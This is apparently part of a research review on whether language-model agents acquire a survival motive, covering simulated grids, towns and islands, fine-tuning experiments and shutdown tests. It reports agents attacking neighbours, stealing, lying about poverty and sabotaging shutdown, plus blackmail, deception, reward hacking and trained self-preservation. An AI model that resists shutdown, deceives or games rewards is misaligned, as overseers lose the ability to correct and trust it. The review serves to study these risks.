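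Current language models are very different from these sheltered agents. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. This doesn't refute Cannell's assumption about his own agents, because he excludes AI that has learned from the internet and warns that such AI could spoil the tests. But it means his method can't tell us much about the models people use now.

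Cannell wants to use the simulations to choose a design, and then train a new AI with that design in the real world. This AI would learn from human knowledge, including what people have written about testing AI. Its designers would have to hope that a design that produced kindness in a simulated world of magic would also produce it in an AI with very different experience. They could not check by repeating the final test, a choice between sacrifice and power, because the AI might guess that the choice wasn't real.

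## Do language models act to keep a simulated body alive?

Unlike Cannell's simulated agents, which would know nothing about the world outside their own, a language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing before it controls a simulated body. Much of that writing is by or about people trying to stay alive. Since 2025, several groups have had such models control simulated bodies. Some models attacked their neighbours for energy, and others gave their own energy away. One agent begged for help while it had the means to recharge. It is hard to tell whether a motive to survive explains any of this behaviour.

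### A body made of text

In these experiments, a program writes a description of the body and its surroundings, including a line such as "Current Energy: 343", and sends it to the model as a prompt. The model replies with its next action, and the program updates the world and writes a new description. The model's weights stay fixed and there is no reward function, unlike in the meadow creature's training. Although the body has an essential variable, the agent has no drive, so any motive to protect the body has to come from the model's earlier training or from the prompt.

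People mostly write as beings who want to live, so a language model trained to predict their writing may have acquired a general tendency to protect whatever body it controls. But it may instead be following instructions, if the prompt states or hints that survival is the aim. It may also recognise a survival story and write what a character in it would do, in which case it might protect its life in one story and sacrifice it in another.

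An experimenter can test for a learned motive to survive by varying the prompt's wording. The simplest comparison rewords the prompt but keeps the rules the same. A stricter one describes death in unfamiliar terms. For example, the prompt could explain that at zero energy the agent's marker moves to list B and it takes no further turns. An agent with a motive to survive should still avoid list B, while one that is acting out a story about death no longer has the words that prompted it to. A third comparison changes the rules so that nothing happens at zero energy. If the agent was keeping its energy up in order to survive, its effort should then fade.

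### Sharing and killing on a grid

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, adapted Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which agents compete for resources. The agents live on a 30 by 30 grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1, and stepping onto a food source adds 50. An agent can use 150 units to produce a copy of itself. It can also share energy with nearby agents, or kill them and take theirs. The prompt contains no instruction to survive, but it does include the words "you die and are removed from the world". It also includes an instruction to give thoughts and feelings before the action each turn.

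Agents that were alone on the grid foraged well. They collected two to three times as much energy when given the coordinates of nearby objects as when shown a map made of text characters. The format probably did not affect what the agents were trying to do, so the energy an agent collects partly measures how well it can read its surroundings.

Masumori and Ikegami studied reproduction using only OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, because a growing population soon becomes expensive to run. With sharing and attacks switched off, the population grew exponentially over 200 steps and few agents died. The researchers see signs of an intrinsic reproductive drive. However, the prompt lists "reproduce" as one of only six main actions, and the agent's status report has lines for its parent and descendants, which is a fairly strong hint to reproduce. Most agents reproduced when they had little more than the 150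 units required. This left them almost nothing to live on, which is odd if they were acting to survive.

The researchers then put several models in a more crowded world, where agents could again share and attack but could reproduce only while there were fewer than 60 of them. GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally. GPT-4.1-mini shared little, and once it had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, it mostly stayed where it was, while GPT-4o kept exploring.

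The extreme scarcity test placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that stands still lasts about 20 steps, and it can last longer only by taking the other's energy. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model attacked or shared, and its results in a second test that involved fetching treasure.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared | Kept to task, poison | Kept to task, safe path |
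|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 33 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 |

GPT-4o sometimes announced what it was about to do. One agent wrote, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." But five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away, which shortened its own life. Masumori and Ikegami count giving energy away as survival-oriented too, because it helps the other agent survive, and they treat reproduction the same way. With a definition this broad, almost anything a model did, other than ignoring its energy, would support the conclusion that all the models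 are survival-oriented.

### Treasure behind the poison

In the second test, the researchers told each agent to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. The route was safe in some trials and crossed a poison zone in others, where the researchers warned in the prompt that an agent stepping into the poison would "die soon". GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku all kept to the task in every safe trial but in only a third of the trials with poison. GPT-4o spent an average of 11 steps near the poison moving sideways or otherwise not going north. GPT-4o-mini also kept to the task in a third of the poison trials, but it did so in only half of the safe ones, so a lack of skill probably explains much of its failure.

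Three of the larger models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, went into the poison every time. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that all language models pick up a survival instinct from human text, unless following instructions easily overrides that instinct, as Masumori and Ikegami suggest it does in larger models. They also write that larger models are more aggressive, although neither GPT-4.1 nor Claude Sonnet 4 attacked anyone.

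An agent that cared only about the treasure would still have good reason to avoid the poison, since it couldn't collect the treasure if it died. The three models that always entered the poison advanced 6.7 steps on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, so they may well have died before reaching the treasure. Refusing to enter may therefore be self-preservation as a means to a goal, as with Omohundro's chess robot, rather than a wish to live. In a better version of the test, models would be told that the poison takes effect only after they have delivered the treasure.

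Which models appear to have the motive also depends on the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half its trials but walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its energy away but usually refused the poison. Only GPT-4o strongly protected itself in both tests. A stable motive to survive should show up in both, whereas a model that responds to each scene separately could easily behave differently in a standoff and on a quest.

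Masumori and Ikegami also tried adding a sentence to the standoff that told the agent it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attacks fell from 83% of trials to 17%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking. The researchers take GPT-4o's change as a sign that its earlier aggression reflected a real survival instinct. That is possible, because an agent that wants to live has less reason to kill if the death it faces is only pretend. But the sentence didn't change the energy rules or what happened when energy reached zero, so one would also expect the drop if the model had moved to a different kind of story. The samples are also small. The reported averages and spreads fit six trials per model, which means that GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the sentence and one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 8% of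 the time.

In preliminary trials they also replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", and found similar behaviour. This makes it less likely that the word "kill" prompted the violence. They don't report using an unfamiliar word for the agent's own death, or running the standoff in a world where reaching zero has no effect.

### When survival is the assignment

In *The Odyssey of the Fittest*, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2025) gave three agents the goal of self-preservation, so they did not test whether a survival motive would appear on its own. The agents played a text adventure that a language model generated. One agent was GPT-4o. The other two were Bayesian agents, which represent what they know as probabilities. NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm, optimised one of them, and stochastic variational inference, a statistical method, optimised the other.

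The scenarios grew harder as the game went on, and afterwards the researchers scored how ethical the agents' choices were. In the February 2025 version of the study, they report that agents behaved unethically when the danger increased. They conclude that designing a very capable AI to put survival first may make unethical decisions more likely.

GPT-4o could be imitating desperate people from its training data, but imitation is a less natural explanation for agents optimised within the game. If all three agents changed in the same way, imitation is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, a language model also wrote the adventure, and it may have made ruthless options the ones that succeed in dangerous situations, as they often do in fiction. An agent that simply chose whatever kept it alive would then score worse and worse on ethics, even if it had no attitude to ethics.

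One could check this by adding a fourth agent that chooses at random. If its ethical score also fell as the danger rose, the options themselves were getting worse. One could also give the same scenarios to agents with a different goal, such as finding treasure, to see whether the survival goal makes any difference. The researchers mention neither check in their summary of the study.

### Crime and death in a simulated town

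In 2026 the company Emergence AI let language models run a simulated town. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of the town, each with ten agents that lived there for 15 days. The agents had more than 120 tools, including ones for writing in a diary and setting fire to buildings. Their energy fell constantly, and an agent died if its energy reached zero. To recharge, an agent had to go home and pay in credits. Each agent started with three credits and could get more by persuading the others that its achievements deserved a grant, by asking for credits, or by stealing them.

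Emergence AI's own report, *Emergence World*, describes five towns of AI agents, four of which each ran on a single model. In the town that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, all ten agents survived and committed no crimes. All ten also survived on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but they committed 683 crimes. The agents on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast committed 183 crimes and were all dead after about four days. Those on GPT-5-mini committed only two, but they neglected to do what survival required and died within a week. The fifth town mixed the four models and ended with three survivors. The report gives 352 crimes for it, although a breakdown by agent in Akkil and colleagues adds up to 237.

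Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* describes the agents as turning to crime in order to live, but the offences in the mixed town give little support to this. Of the 237 offences, only 24 were theft, the one kind that brings in the credits that pay for energy. Another 158 were violent or threatening acts. The remaining 55 were arson, which closes a building for four hours, and the rules list no benefit for the arsonist.

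The prompts could explain much of the violence more simply. Each agent needed influence as well as energy, and the prompt listed punching and intimidating people among the ways to restore influence, followed immediately by a warning that physical violence is criminal. One agent in each town was assigned to stir up conflict, with physical confrontation among its suggested methods. The arson tool's description reserved it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The designers included these tools to create moral dilemmas. The prompts may have led some agents to see crime as part of the role, though they can't explain why the Claude agents held back, since every town had the same prompts.

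According to Live Science, the makers think the models turned to crime because they had plenty of time to develop distinct personalities. That explanation doesn't fit the Grok town very well. In the log that Akkil and colleagues published, one agent punched another on the first day, the first theft followed within 75 minutes, and five agents had broken the rules by nightfall.

The agents' behaviour when they were short of energy is more revealing than their crimes. One Grok agent, called Mira, kept announcing that its energy was at 0% and that it was dying, and begged for a single credit. It had about 15 credits at the time but never recharged. This resembles the test of putting food in front of a hungry creature, and the agent failed it. Mira looks more like it was acting out dying than trying to stay alive, although it may have been confused about how recharging worked.

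The Claude agents told similar lies more often. Akkil and colleagues checked pleas of poverty in that town against the record of credits and confirmed that 18 were false, although they counted a plea to five neighbours as five pleas. These agents did stay alive, so they might have lied in order to survive. But pretending to be close to death was also a good way to get credits for any purpose.

Residents could vote to remove one of the town's agents, which ended that agent's existence. In the best-known episode, according to Emergence AI, an agent named Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal after its relationships and the town's government had broken down. In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Its prompt had given its ultimate goal as "live, explore, thrive", so it wasn't simply following instructions. It may have been giving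 its character a fitting end, but one event isn't enough to tell.

The behaviour of another agent, Kade, has more than one possible explanation. Kade ran on Claude and broke no rules in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, another agent burned down Kade's home twice, and Kade responded by threatening the arsonist once and stealing from it twice. Emergence AI suggests that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their neighbours in order to compete or survive. Agents need their homes to recharge, so survival may have been part of Kade's motive. But these were Kade's only offences in 4,122 actions, and all three were against the agent that had burned its home. Revenge would explain them at least as well, and so would playing a character who takes revenge.

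The study varied only the model. Every agent read "YOU WILL DIE" next to its energy level, and Emergence AI reports no town with milder wording, an unfamiliar name for death or an energy level that had no consequences. The company ran each town several times, with broadly similar outcomes, but published figures from only one run of each. It says explicitly that it is not making causal claims about the models.

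### An island where nothing dies

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT (2026) put 13 agents on a simulated island where they had no energy level and could not die. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and spent 30 hours on its own copy of the island. It could walk, jump, and carry or throw a few objects, and if it fell off the edge, it reappeared at its starting point. Every hour the island returned to its original state and the agent started a new session, keeping only the files in its workspace.

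When the agents had no task, they invented their own. They built towers, climbed the highest rocks, made pictures out of blocks and ran small physics experiments. One tried to hop all the way round a ring of eight blocks without touching the ground. Another checked its record of 50 juggling catches, realised that the cube had never left its hands, cancelled the record and started again under stricter rules. So a language model can keep up purposeful behaviour without any bodily need, and the same behaviour in a survival world is not by itself a sign that the agent is trying to survive. GPT-4o may also have been acting without such a need when it kept exploring the grid after it had plenty of energy.

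The island study separates skill from motive better than the survival studies do, because the agents' skills were stored in notes that the researchers could edit. Agents with 30 hours of notes got an average of 10.3 objects onto the tallest rock in an hour, while newcomers managed 3.5. When the researchers erased from an agent's files every mention of one technique for making extra blocks, the agent built two towers instead of six but did as well as before on three other tasks.

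Cloos and colleagues also tested how much the agents' curiosity depended on the prompt. The original Claude agents had a file that described them as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Five more Claude agents ran without this file and with a much shorter prompt, and the researchers saw no clear difference in the range of things they did. Agents running on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 had the file but did far less, and only one of the five GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower. These results suggest that the tendency to play came mainly from the model's training, or perhaps from the coding tool that connected it to the island, since each model used a different one.

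Most of the survival studies lack a rewording test like this one, but the test doesn't rule out imitation. Even the agents with the shorter prompt got an automatic message whenever they stopped, asking them to continue doing whatever they wanted. In Slashdot's *Left Alone With Nothing To Do, AI Agents Started Playing* (2026), the cognitive scientist Eunice Yiu says the models may be genuinely playing, but may also be trying to follow the prompt or imitate people. Phillip Isola, who co-wrote the study, says the system "learned from our culture".

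To wear the ring, one agent on the island put it down at the starting point, walked off the edge and reappeared inside it. Some of the trained agents in *EVAAA* also died on purpose, to reset an episode that was going badly. Neither kind of agent lost anything lasting, whereas an agent that dies on the Sugarscape grid does not come back. The three worlds differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison, but the island would be a good place to test whether making death permanent changes what agents do.

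The experimenters could give the agents an energy level that falls over time. In half the runs, reaching zero would only send the agent back to the starting point. In the other half, it would also permanently erase the agent's notes. Within each half, some prompts would call this event death and others would use an invented word, but all would explain the consequences. If agents avoided the event only when it was called death, they would be responding to the word. If they protected their notes under either name but didn't avoid being sent back to the start, they would have a motive that didn't depend on the event being called death. The experimenters would also have to hide the purpose of the study, since in early runs on the island some agents realised they were in an experiment and began writing about what it was testing.

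## Does a motive trained into a language model spread to unrelated situations?

The agents on the island and in the simulated town ran on models with fixed weights, so nothing that happened there could give the models a lasting motive. A language model trained by reward to keep a simulated body alive would be a closer match to the meadow creature. Researchers could then give it ordinary office work and see whether it had become more cautious or more reluctant to be replaced. Nobody seems to have published this experiment. In the closest substitutes, researchers train a model on something else, such as bad code, gloomy remarks about late buses or a wish to go on existing, and then test it on other tasks.

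### From bad code to threats

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained finished models further) on simple coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) recounts that a model trained this way began to express desires to harm people or take over the world, which have no obvious connection with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

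Even affected models give mostly normal answers. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) put questions from Betley's study to models fine-tuned in ways known to produce the effect. Between 8.9% and 17.4% of the answers were misaligned.

Learning to cheat can have a similar result. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to earn reward on coding tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring, known as reward hacking. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the models went on to misbehave more widely. Standard safety training made them behave well in chat-like conversations, but the misbehaviour persisted when they worked as agents. If a survival motive followed the same pattern, asking the model whether it wanted to live would not be enough to detect it.

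However, training a model to cheat doesn't always make it misbehave in other situations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking, gave no misaligned answers on the main test. The only sign of a problem on those questions was that a pattern of activity inside the network, linked to morally dubious characters, had become stronger.

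### What sort of character would write this?

Marks and colleagues explain these results by how developers train language models. In the first stage, the model learns to predict text by and about all sorts of people, fictional characters and machines, which it does better if it can simulate them. Later training picks out and refines one character, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. Each new training example is then evidence about who the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues therefore predict what a model will learn from an answer by asking what sort of character would have given it.

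One can put a simple version of this idea into Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence:

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\,P(y \mid x, c)$$

Here $c$ is a possible character, $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the answer in the training example. Suppose the model starts with 99% of its probability on a helpful character and 1% on a malicious one. The malicious character would insert a security hole half the time, and the helpful one would do so by accident 1% of the time. After one example with a hole, the malicious character's probability rises to about a third. After two, it is 96%. Real training doesn't calculate these numbers, but they illustrate how a little narrow evidence could have a large effect on a model's general behaviour.

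It also suggests a remedy, which is to have the prompt explicitly ask for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security. Both characters would then write it, so the shares would barely change. When researchers tried this "inoculation prompting", keeping the same insecure code but changing the prompts to request it, the resulting models did not become broadly misaligned. MacDiarmid and colleagues eliminated the spread in a related way, by training models on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour. Both results are hard to explain if the broad misalignment comes from practice at writing bad code or cheating.

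The Assistant can apparently pick up traits from other characters too. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters, which contained no direct evidence about what the Assistant was like. The Assistant still acquired some of the characters' traits and behaviour.

### Late buses and "I don't know"

Wu and colleagues tested whether a single belief about oneself would spread in language models the way the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy predicts it does in people. In that theory, a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes what people notice, how they explain events and whether they try at all. The researchers wrote short first-person reactions to everyday events, each from the point of view of someone who held one of six beliefs. Three were that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the other three were their opposites.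 The researchers trained ten models, with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters, on one belief at a time. The reactions almost never named the belief.

They then used a questionnaire of 96 situations, each with six possible replies, and recorded the reply to which the model gave the highest probability. At least half of the questions covered topics absent from the training, such as how to cope with a problem or what one remembers of an event. On these, the models chose the reply matching the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, compared with 16.7% before training. The shift was more than general negativity, because a model trained on "incapable" moved towards that belief more than towards the other two negative ones. Models trained on "unlovable" were an exception, moving even further towards "worthless".

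The belief also changed what the models did. Models trained on "incapable" were about three to six times as likely as those trained on "capable" to answer "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer correctly. Models trained on "worthless" stated needs of their own less often. But at most 0.1% of their answers to the questions about misalignment were misaligned, so a trained belief can spread widely without causing every kind of bad behaviour.

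Two other results suggest that the models learned partly a view of people in general and did not simply take on a new character. When the researchers attributed the same reactions to someone called Sam, the belief still spread, although less. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the shift was 16.5 percentage points instead of 22.0. In all versions of the training, the models' judgements of other people changed about as much as their judgements of themselves, even when the other person had never appeared in the training.

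### Training a wish to continue

None of the beliefs Wu and colleagues studied concerned survival. In 2026, James Chua and colleagues came closer to that subject by fine-tuning models to claim to be conscious. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) reports that the models then expressed sadness about being shut down, wanted lasting memory and more autonomy, and disliked having their reasoning monitored. The training text mentioned none of these attitudes. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open models, and the models remained cooperative on practical tasks.

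This is the clearest sign that a concern with survival can arise from training on something else. The character explanation fits it well, since people and fictional robots who say they are conscious usually don't want to die. But these were mostly stated preferences, and a model that says shutdown makes it sad may still do nothing to prevent it.

Ishikawa and colleagues directly trained a wish to continue existing into language models, then tested the models' ordinary abilities. They wrote 100 questions, including "Do you want to continue existing?" and "Do you fear death?", and used 90 of them to train five small models by reinforcement learning. They used each model's original version to judge the answers, rewarding those that expressed feelings and a sense of self. Because any extra training can damage a model, they also trained a second set with the reward reversed. One reversed model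 generated an answer stating that it had no self and therefore no anxiety about ending, while its counterpart's answer included the phrase "the fleeting nature of life".

The two sets of models usually differed very little on standard tests of reasoning, planning and following instructions. All five models trained to express feelings did slightly worse on a test of truthfulness, by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points. They were slightly more likely to give the correct answer when a user had offered an opinion, though for some models the gain was no larger than the variation between training runs. So the training changed how the models talked about death but had little effect on their scores. However, the tests measured ability, and a model could become more protective of itself and still score just as well.

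de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested self-protection in conversation. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on single answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving. They then put it into 36 new scenarios about being shut down, replaced, moved or locked out, in which another model talked to it for up to eight turns and a judge scored its self-preservation from 1 to 10. In one, the model ran a university help desk during a change of accounts. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that it stay available, citing what it had learned about the users' problems. It scored 8, although it neither refused nor deceived anyone.

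These scenarios were new, but they all raised the subject the model had been trained on, so the generalisation was fairly narrow. The model argued hardest for its own survival when the training answers explained why its continuation mattered. Answers that left out its personal stake and gave only practical arguments had less effect.

In a simpler experiment, the same researchers trained a model to put its final answers to maths questions in a box, and it did the same for only 10.3% of other questions. When each training answer also included a sentence stating that the model always puts its final answer in a box, the figure rose to 94.5%. An irrelevant sentence about the question being one of a larger set raised it to 62.5%, which the researchers could not explain. Still, these results are a reason to expect less spread from a survival game than from Chua's texts, because a reward for eating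 berries provides examples of staying alive but no statement of why it matters.

### Cautious, but about what?

A language model trained to keep a body alive might also learn to avoid gambles in general. Drive reduction had a similar effect on the meadow creature, which preferred a guaranteed meal to a gamble with the same average payoff. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse by training models to be cautious and then checking whether they cared more about survival.

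They described the intended character in statements such as "I am risk-averse", and defined exactly how cautious it should be. The value of a sum of money $x$ is

$$u(x) = -e^{-\alpha x}$$

with $\alpha = 0.01$ per dollar. A gamble $X$ is then worth as much as a guaranteed payment of

$$\text{CE}(X) = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\alpha X}\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over possible outcomes. A coin flip between $100 and nothing comes to about $38, so the character prefers a certain $40. It isn't timid, though, and would take a 75% chance of $600 over a certain $5.

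The researchers trained four models to answer as if this description were always in their prompt. The training used open-ended problems, while the tests listed gambles to choose from. The models became more cautious, although the two from Google's Gemma family learned the description much more readily than the two Qwen models. In the Gemma models, caution about money carried over strongly to hours of computing time, and more weakly to human lives and other people's money. Descriptions of who the model was worked better than rules about what to do in a given situation, as the character explanation would predict.

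The side effects were harder to predict. All four models became more inclined to choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later, but their scores on a questionnaire about survival instinct moved in different directions. Training a model to be cautious therefore didn't reliably make it anxious about its own survival, though people might expect the two traits to go together. The experiment doesn't settle whether training a survival instinct would produce caution.

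### What a shutdown test can pick up

Greater resistance to shutdown isn't always evidence that a model has a motive to survive. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find small training sets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour unexpectedly. Each set had about 150 questions and answers, and resisting shutdown was one of eight behaviours they targeted. They found 6,575 such sets using a single small model, and 72% of the sets had the intended effect on all five other models tested.

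The researchers then asked machine-learning experts to read some of the sets and predict their effects. In 63% of trials, the experts chose a behaviour that the set had caused, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The search had aimed only eight of the 64 sets in the comparison at shutdown resistance, but 67% of the 64 increased it.

Ye and colleagues suspect that the model showed more resistance to shutdown after fine-tuning because it had become more willing to answer questions about it. Before fine-tuning, it often gave a disclaimer or a stock refusal. Almost any further training made it more willing to answer, and some of its answers then counted as resistance. A similar rise after training on a survival game would therefore mean little without a control. Chua's result is harder to explain this way, because the preferences it revealed went well beyond shutdown, but a smaller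 effect could easily have this cause.

The wording of a test's instructions can also affect the result. *Existential Indifference* (2026) cites experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials to finish a task, despite instructions not to interfere. But *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time, in over 500 trials each. Models still complied when told they would be wiped and replaced, which should have provoked any wish to survive. The models that resisted were probably trying to finish the task. A test of survival training would need to include the clearer instruction, and ideally a version with no unfinished task.

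### Games that improve reasoning

Training language models on games improves their performance on other tasks, at least in skill. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained models by having them play against themselves at noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game. The models then did better on eight reasoning tests, most of them in mathematics, without having trained on any mathematics. They also outperformed models trained to imitate 25,000 expert games. The researchers traced part of the gain to ways of reasoning that are useful in both the games and the tests, such as working through a problem case by case or calculating the expected value of a choice.

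Other habits are useful only in the game. *Stratagem* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns "King beats Queen" in a card game. To counter this, the method gives more weight in training to games in which the reasoning looks transferable.

A model that learned to forage might likewise become better at planning without caring more about survival. The game studies can't confirm this, because a maths test wouldn't show whether a model had also come to want to win more. Competition may affect more than skill. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language-model agents in a text-based bidding game drifted towards deceiving one another without being prompted, and developed justifications for it.

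*GlyphBench* (2026) trains copies of one small model on games, maths or code, then gives them all the same reasoning problems. The same design could test whether a skill and a motive spread together, if one of the games were about keeping a body alive and questions and tasks about shutdown were added at the end.

### Would a drive to survive spread further in a language model?

The meadow creature starts with random weights, so it can only learn to connect low energy with things it finds in the meadow. A maze agent trained in stages likewise learned to value little more than colours and shapes. A language model already connects the wish to live with fear, bargaining, secrecy and resistance to being replaced, because people have written about them together. If training made the Assistant more like someone who wants to live, these other traits might appear without being trained directly, as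 seems to have happened in Chua's models.

But by the same explanation, ordinary survival training should have little effect. Almost any character controlling a hungry figure would walk it to the berries, so doing this is almost no evidence of what kind of character the Assistant is. Attacking a starving neighbour for its energy is much stronger evidence, because a ruthless character would do it far more often than a kind one. What spreads may therefore depend less on the drive than on what the model has to do to survive. A prompt that presents the simulation as a game should weaken the effect further, much as asking for insecure code did.

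Researchers also disagree about the explanation. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow training wears away a model's existing safety training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) accepts that the Assistant's character shifts, but proposes that the model's ability to keep characters distinct also deteriorates. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the character explanation doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be. For example, a model might plead not to be deleted in one conversation and accept deletion in the next.

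Wu and colleagues' results suggest that erosion is not the full explanation. Training a model to fear its ending and training it to accept its ending would both wear away the same restraints, so erosion alone should produce much the same side effects, but the two beliefs pushed their models in opposite directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also describes evidence that examples written in character produce misalignment that is stronger and transfers more readily than examples that are merely wrong, while leaving the model's abilities intact. Erosion may still add to the effect, especially in small models, and it could explain some of the extra shutdown resistance that Ye and colleagues found.

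However a motive spreads, it may not last. de la Fuente and Conmy studied a larger model that other researchers had trained on a philosophy of impermanence, to make it less likely to kill or to copy itself elsewhere in tests. Further training on harmless material could erase this behaviour while leaving the model's abilities intact. The behaviour lasted better when the original training included some of the model's own ordinary answers. A motive from a survival game might fade just as easily, since developers usually train a model on many other things afterwards. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can leave bad behaviour hidden until something in the prompt triggers it. A survival motive that no longer appeared in any ordinary test might therefore return when a prompt included an energy level.

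## What are the risks of giving an AI needs of its own?

Resistance to shutdown is the most obvious danger of giving an AI needs. If a survival motive came back whenever a prompt mentioned an energy level, it would matter most when somebody was trying to switch the model off. The agent might also keep seeking more however much it had, competition might make its drives more selfish, and it might suffer.

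### A reason to stay switched on

An agent that values its own continuation has a reason to stop people from switching it off. The usual reply is that a capable agent would have such a reason anyway. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, can't win games while it is off. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews experiments in which language models from several developers sometimes used sabotage, blackmail or deception to avoid being shut down or replaced. Chin attributes this to the pursuit of goals and sees no evidence of a survival drive like an animal's. If AI will resist shutdown in any case, building in a wish to survive might seem to add little to the risk.

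Giving an agent a built-in drive to protect itself changes how designers can limit that behaviour. If an agent protects itself only to complete a task, they can change the task, the information it gets or the actions open to it. A motive inside the agent, as Chin points out, would call for some restraint on its internal state. Instructing the agent that shutdown takes priority over the task addresses only its task-related reason for protecting itself. A built-in drive can also make an agent protect itself even if the agent is too simple to plan.

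However, designers who write a drive can choose what counts as death. Pausing the meadow program does not lower the creature's energy. Under the drive-reduction reward, a well-fed creature loses nothing when the simulation ends. For the same reason, it might jump off a cliff. Designers can prevent the jump by rewarding the creature for every step it stays alive, but then it also loses reward when it is switched off. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 0.1 per step, an endless life with an average deviation of 2 has a total discounted reward of 8, so a creature that understood the off switch would accept any penalty below 8 to stop someone pressing it.

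One way around this is to make the agent indifferent to interruption, an idea that Chin traces to work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong. The agent would have to treat falling off a cliff as a serious loss but being switched off as no loss, and a trained network may not learn the distinction. This would be even harder for a robot with the "actual needs" that Solms has in mind. If the robot has a drive to keep its battery charged, removing the battery to stop it also deprives it of something it needs.

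Chin would rather not depend on the agent's motives. Developers can limit which tools the agent can use unsupervised, and build a shutdown mechanism that works whether or not the agent agrees. These precautions make sense for any capable agent, but they matter more for one with a drive to persist, because persistence is useful on a long task but dangerous if the agent treats human correction as an obstacle.

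### Can an agent have enough?

In a standard example of dangerous AI, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips always has a reason to make more. The meadow creature's hunger is bounded, since overeating reduces its reward. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher in Estonia, argues that AI should have several bounded needs like this. No single need would then justify extreme measures, and an agent that had met them all could rest. Squaring each need's deviation from its target helps keep the needs in balance. Two needs that are each 5 units off target produce a total penalty of 50, while one need that is 10 units off produces a penalty of 100.

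This works only if the agent keeps to its set points. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in simulated worlds that consisted of a few numbers. Each model attempted four tasks ten times each, with 100 steps per attempt. At every step, the model received its current levels and latest rewards and replied with an amount to consume, while its weights stayed fixed.

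Both models mostly kept a single need near its target when its level also drifted at random. With two independent needs, they often consumed far too much for one of them. In one run, GPT-4o mini began raising its consumption five units at a time, from 15 to 20 to 25, and was taking 325 by step 99. That need finished 10,978 units above its target of 100, while the other finished 3 above. In another run, the model managed both needs well for about 40 steps before it started to overeat. In a third, it brought one need down from 48 units too high to 31 by waiting, but then went back to eating, and the need ended 131 too high.

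The other two tasks tested related kinds of restraint. In one, the models harvested potatoes from a patch that grew back faster when they left more in the ground. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too many, though it never emptied the patch. GPT-4o mini took too few, and in one run it cycled between taking 2, 3 and 4 potatoes while 20 remained.

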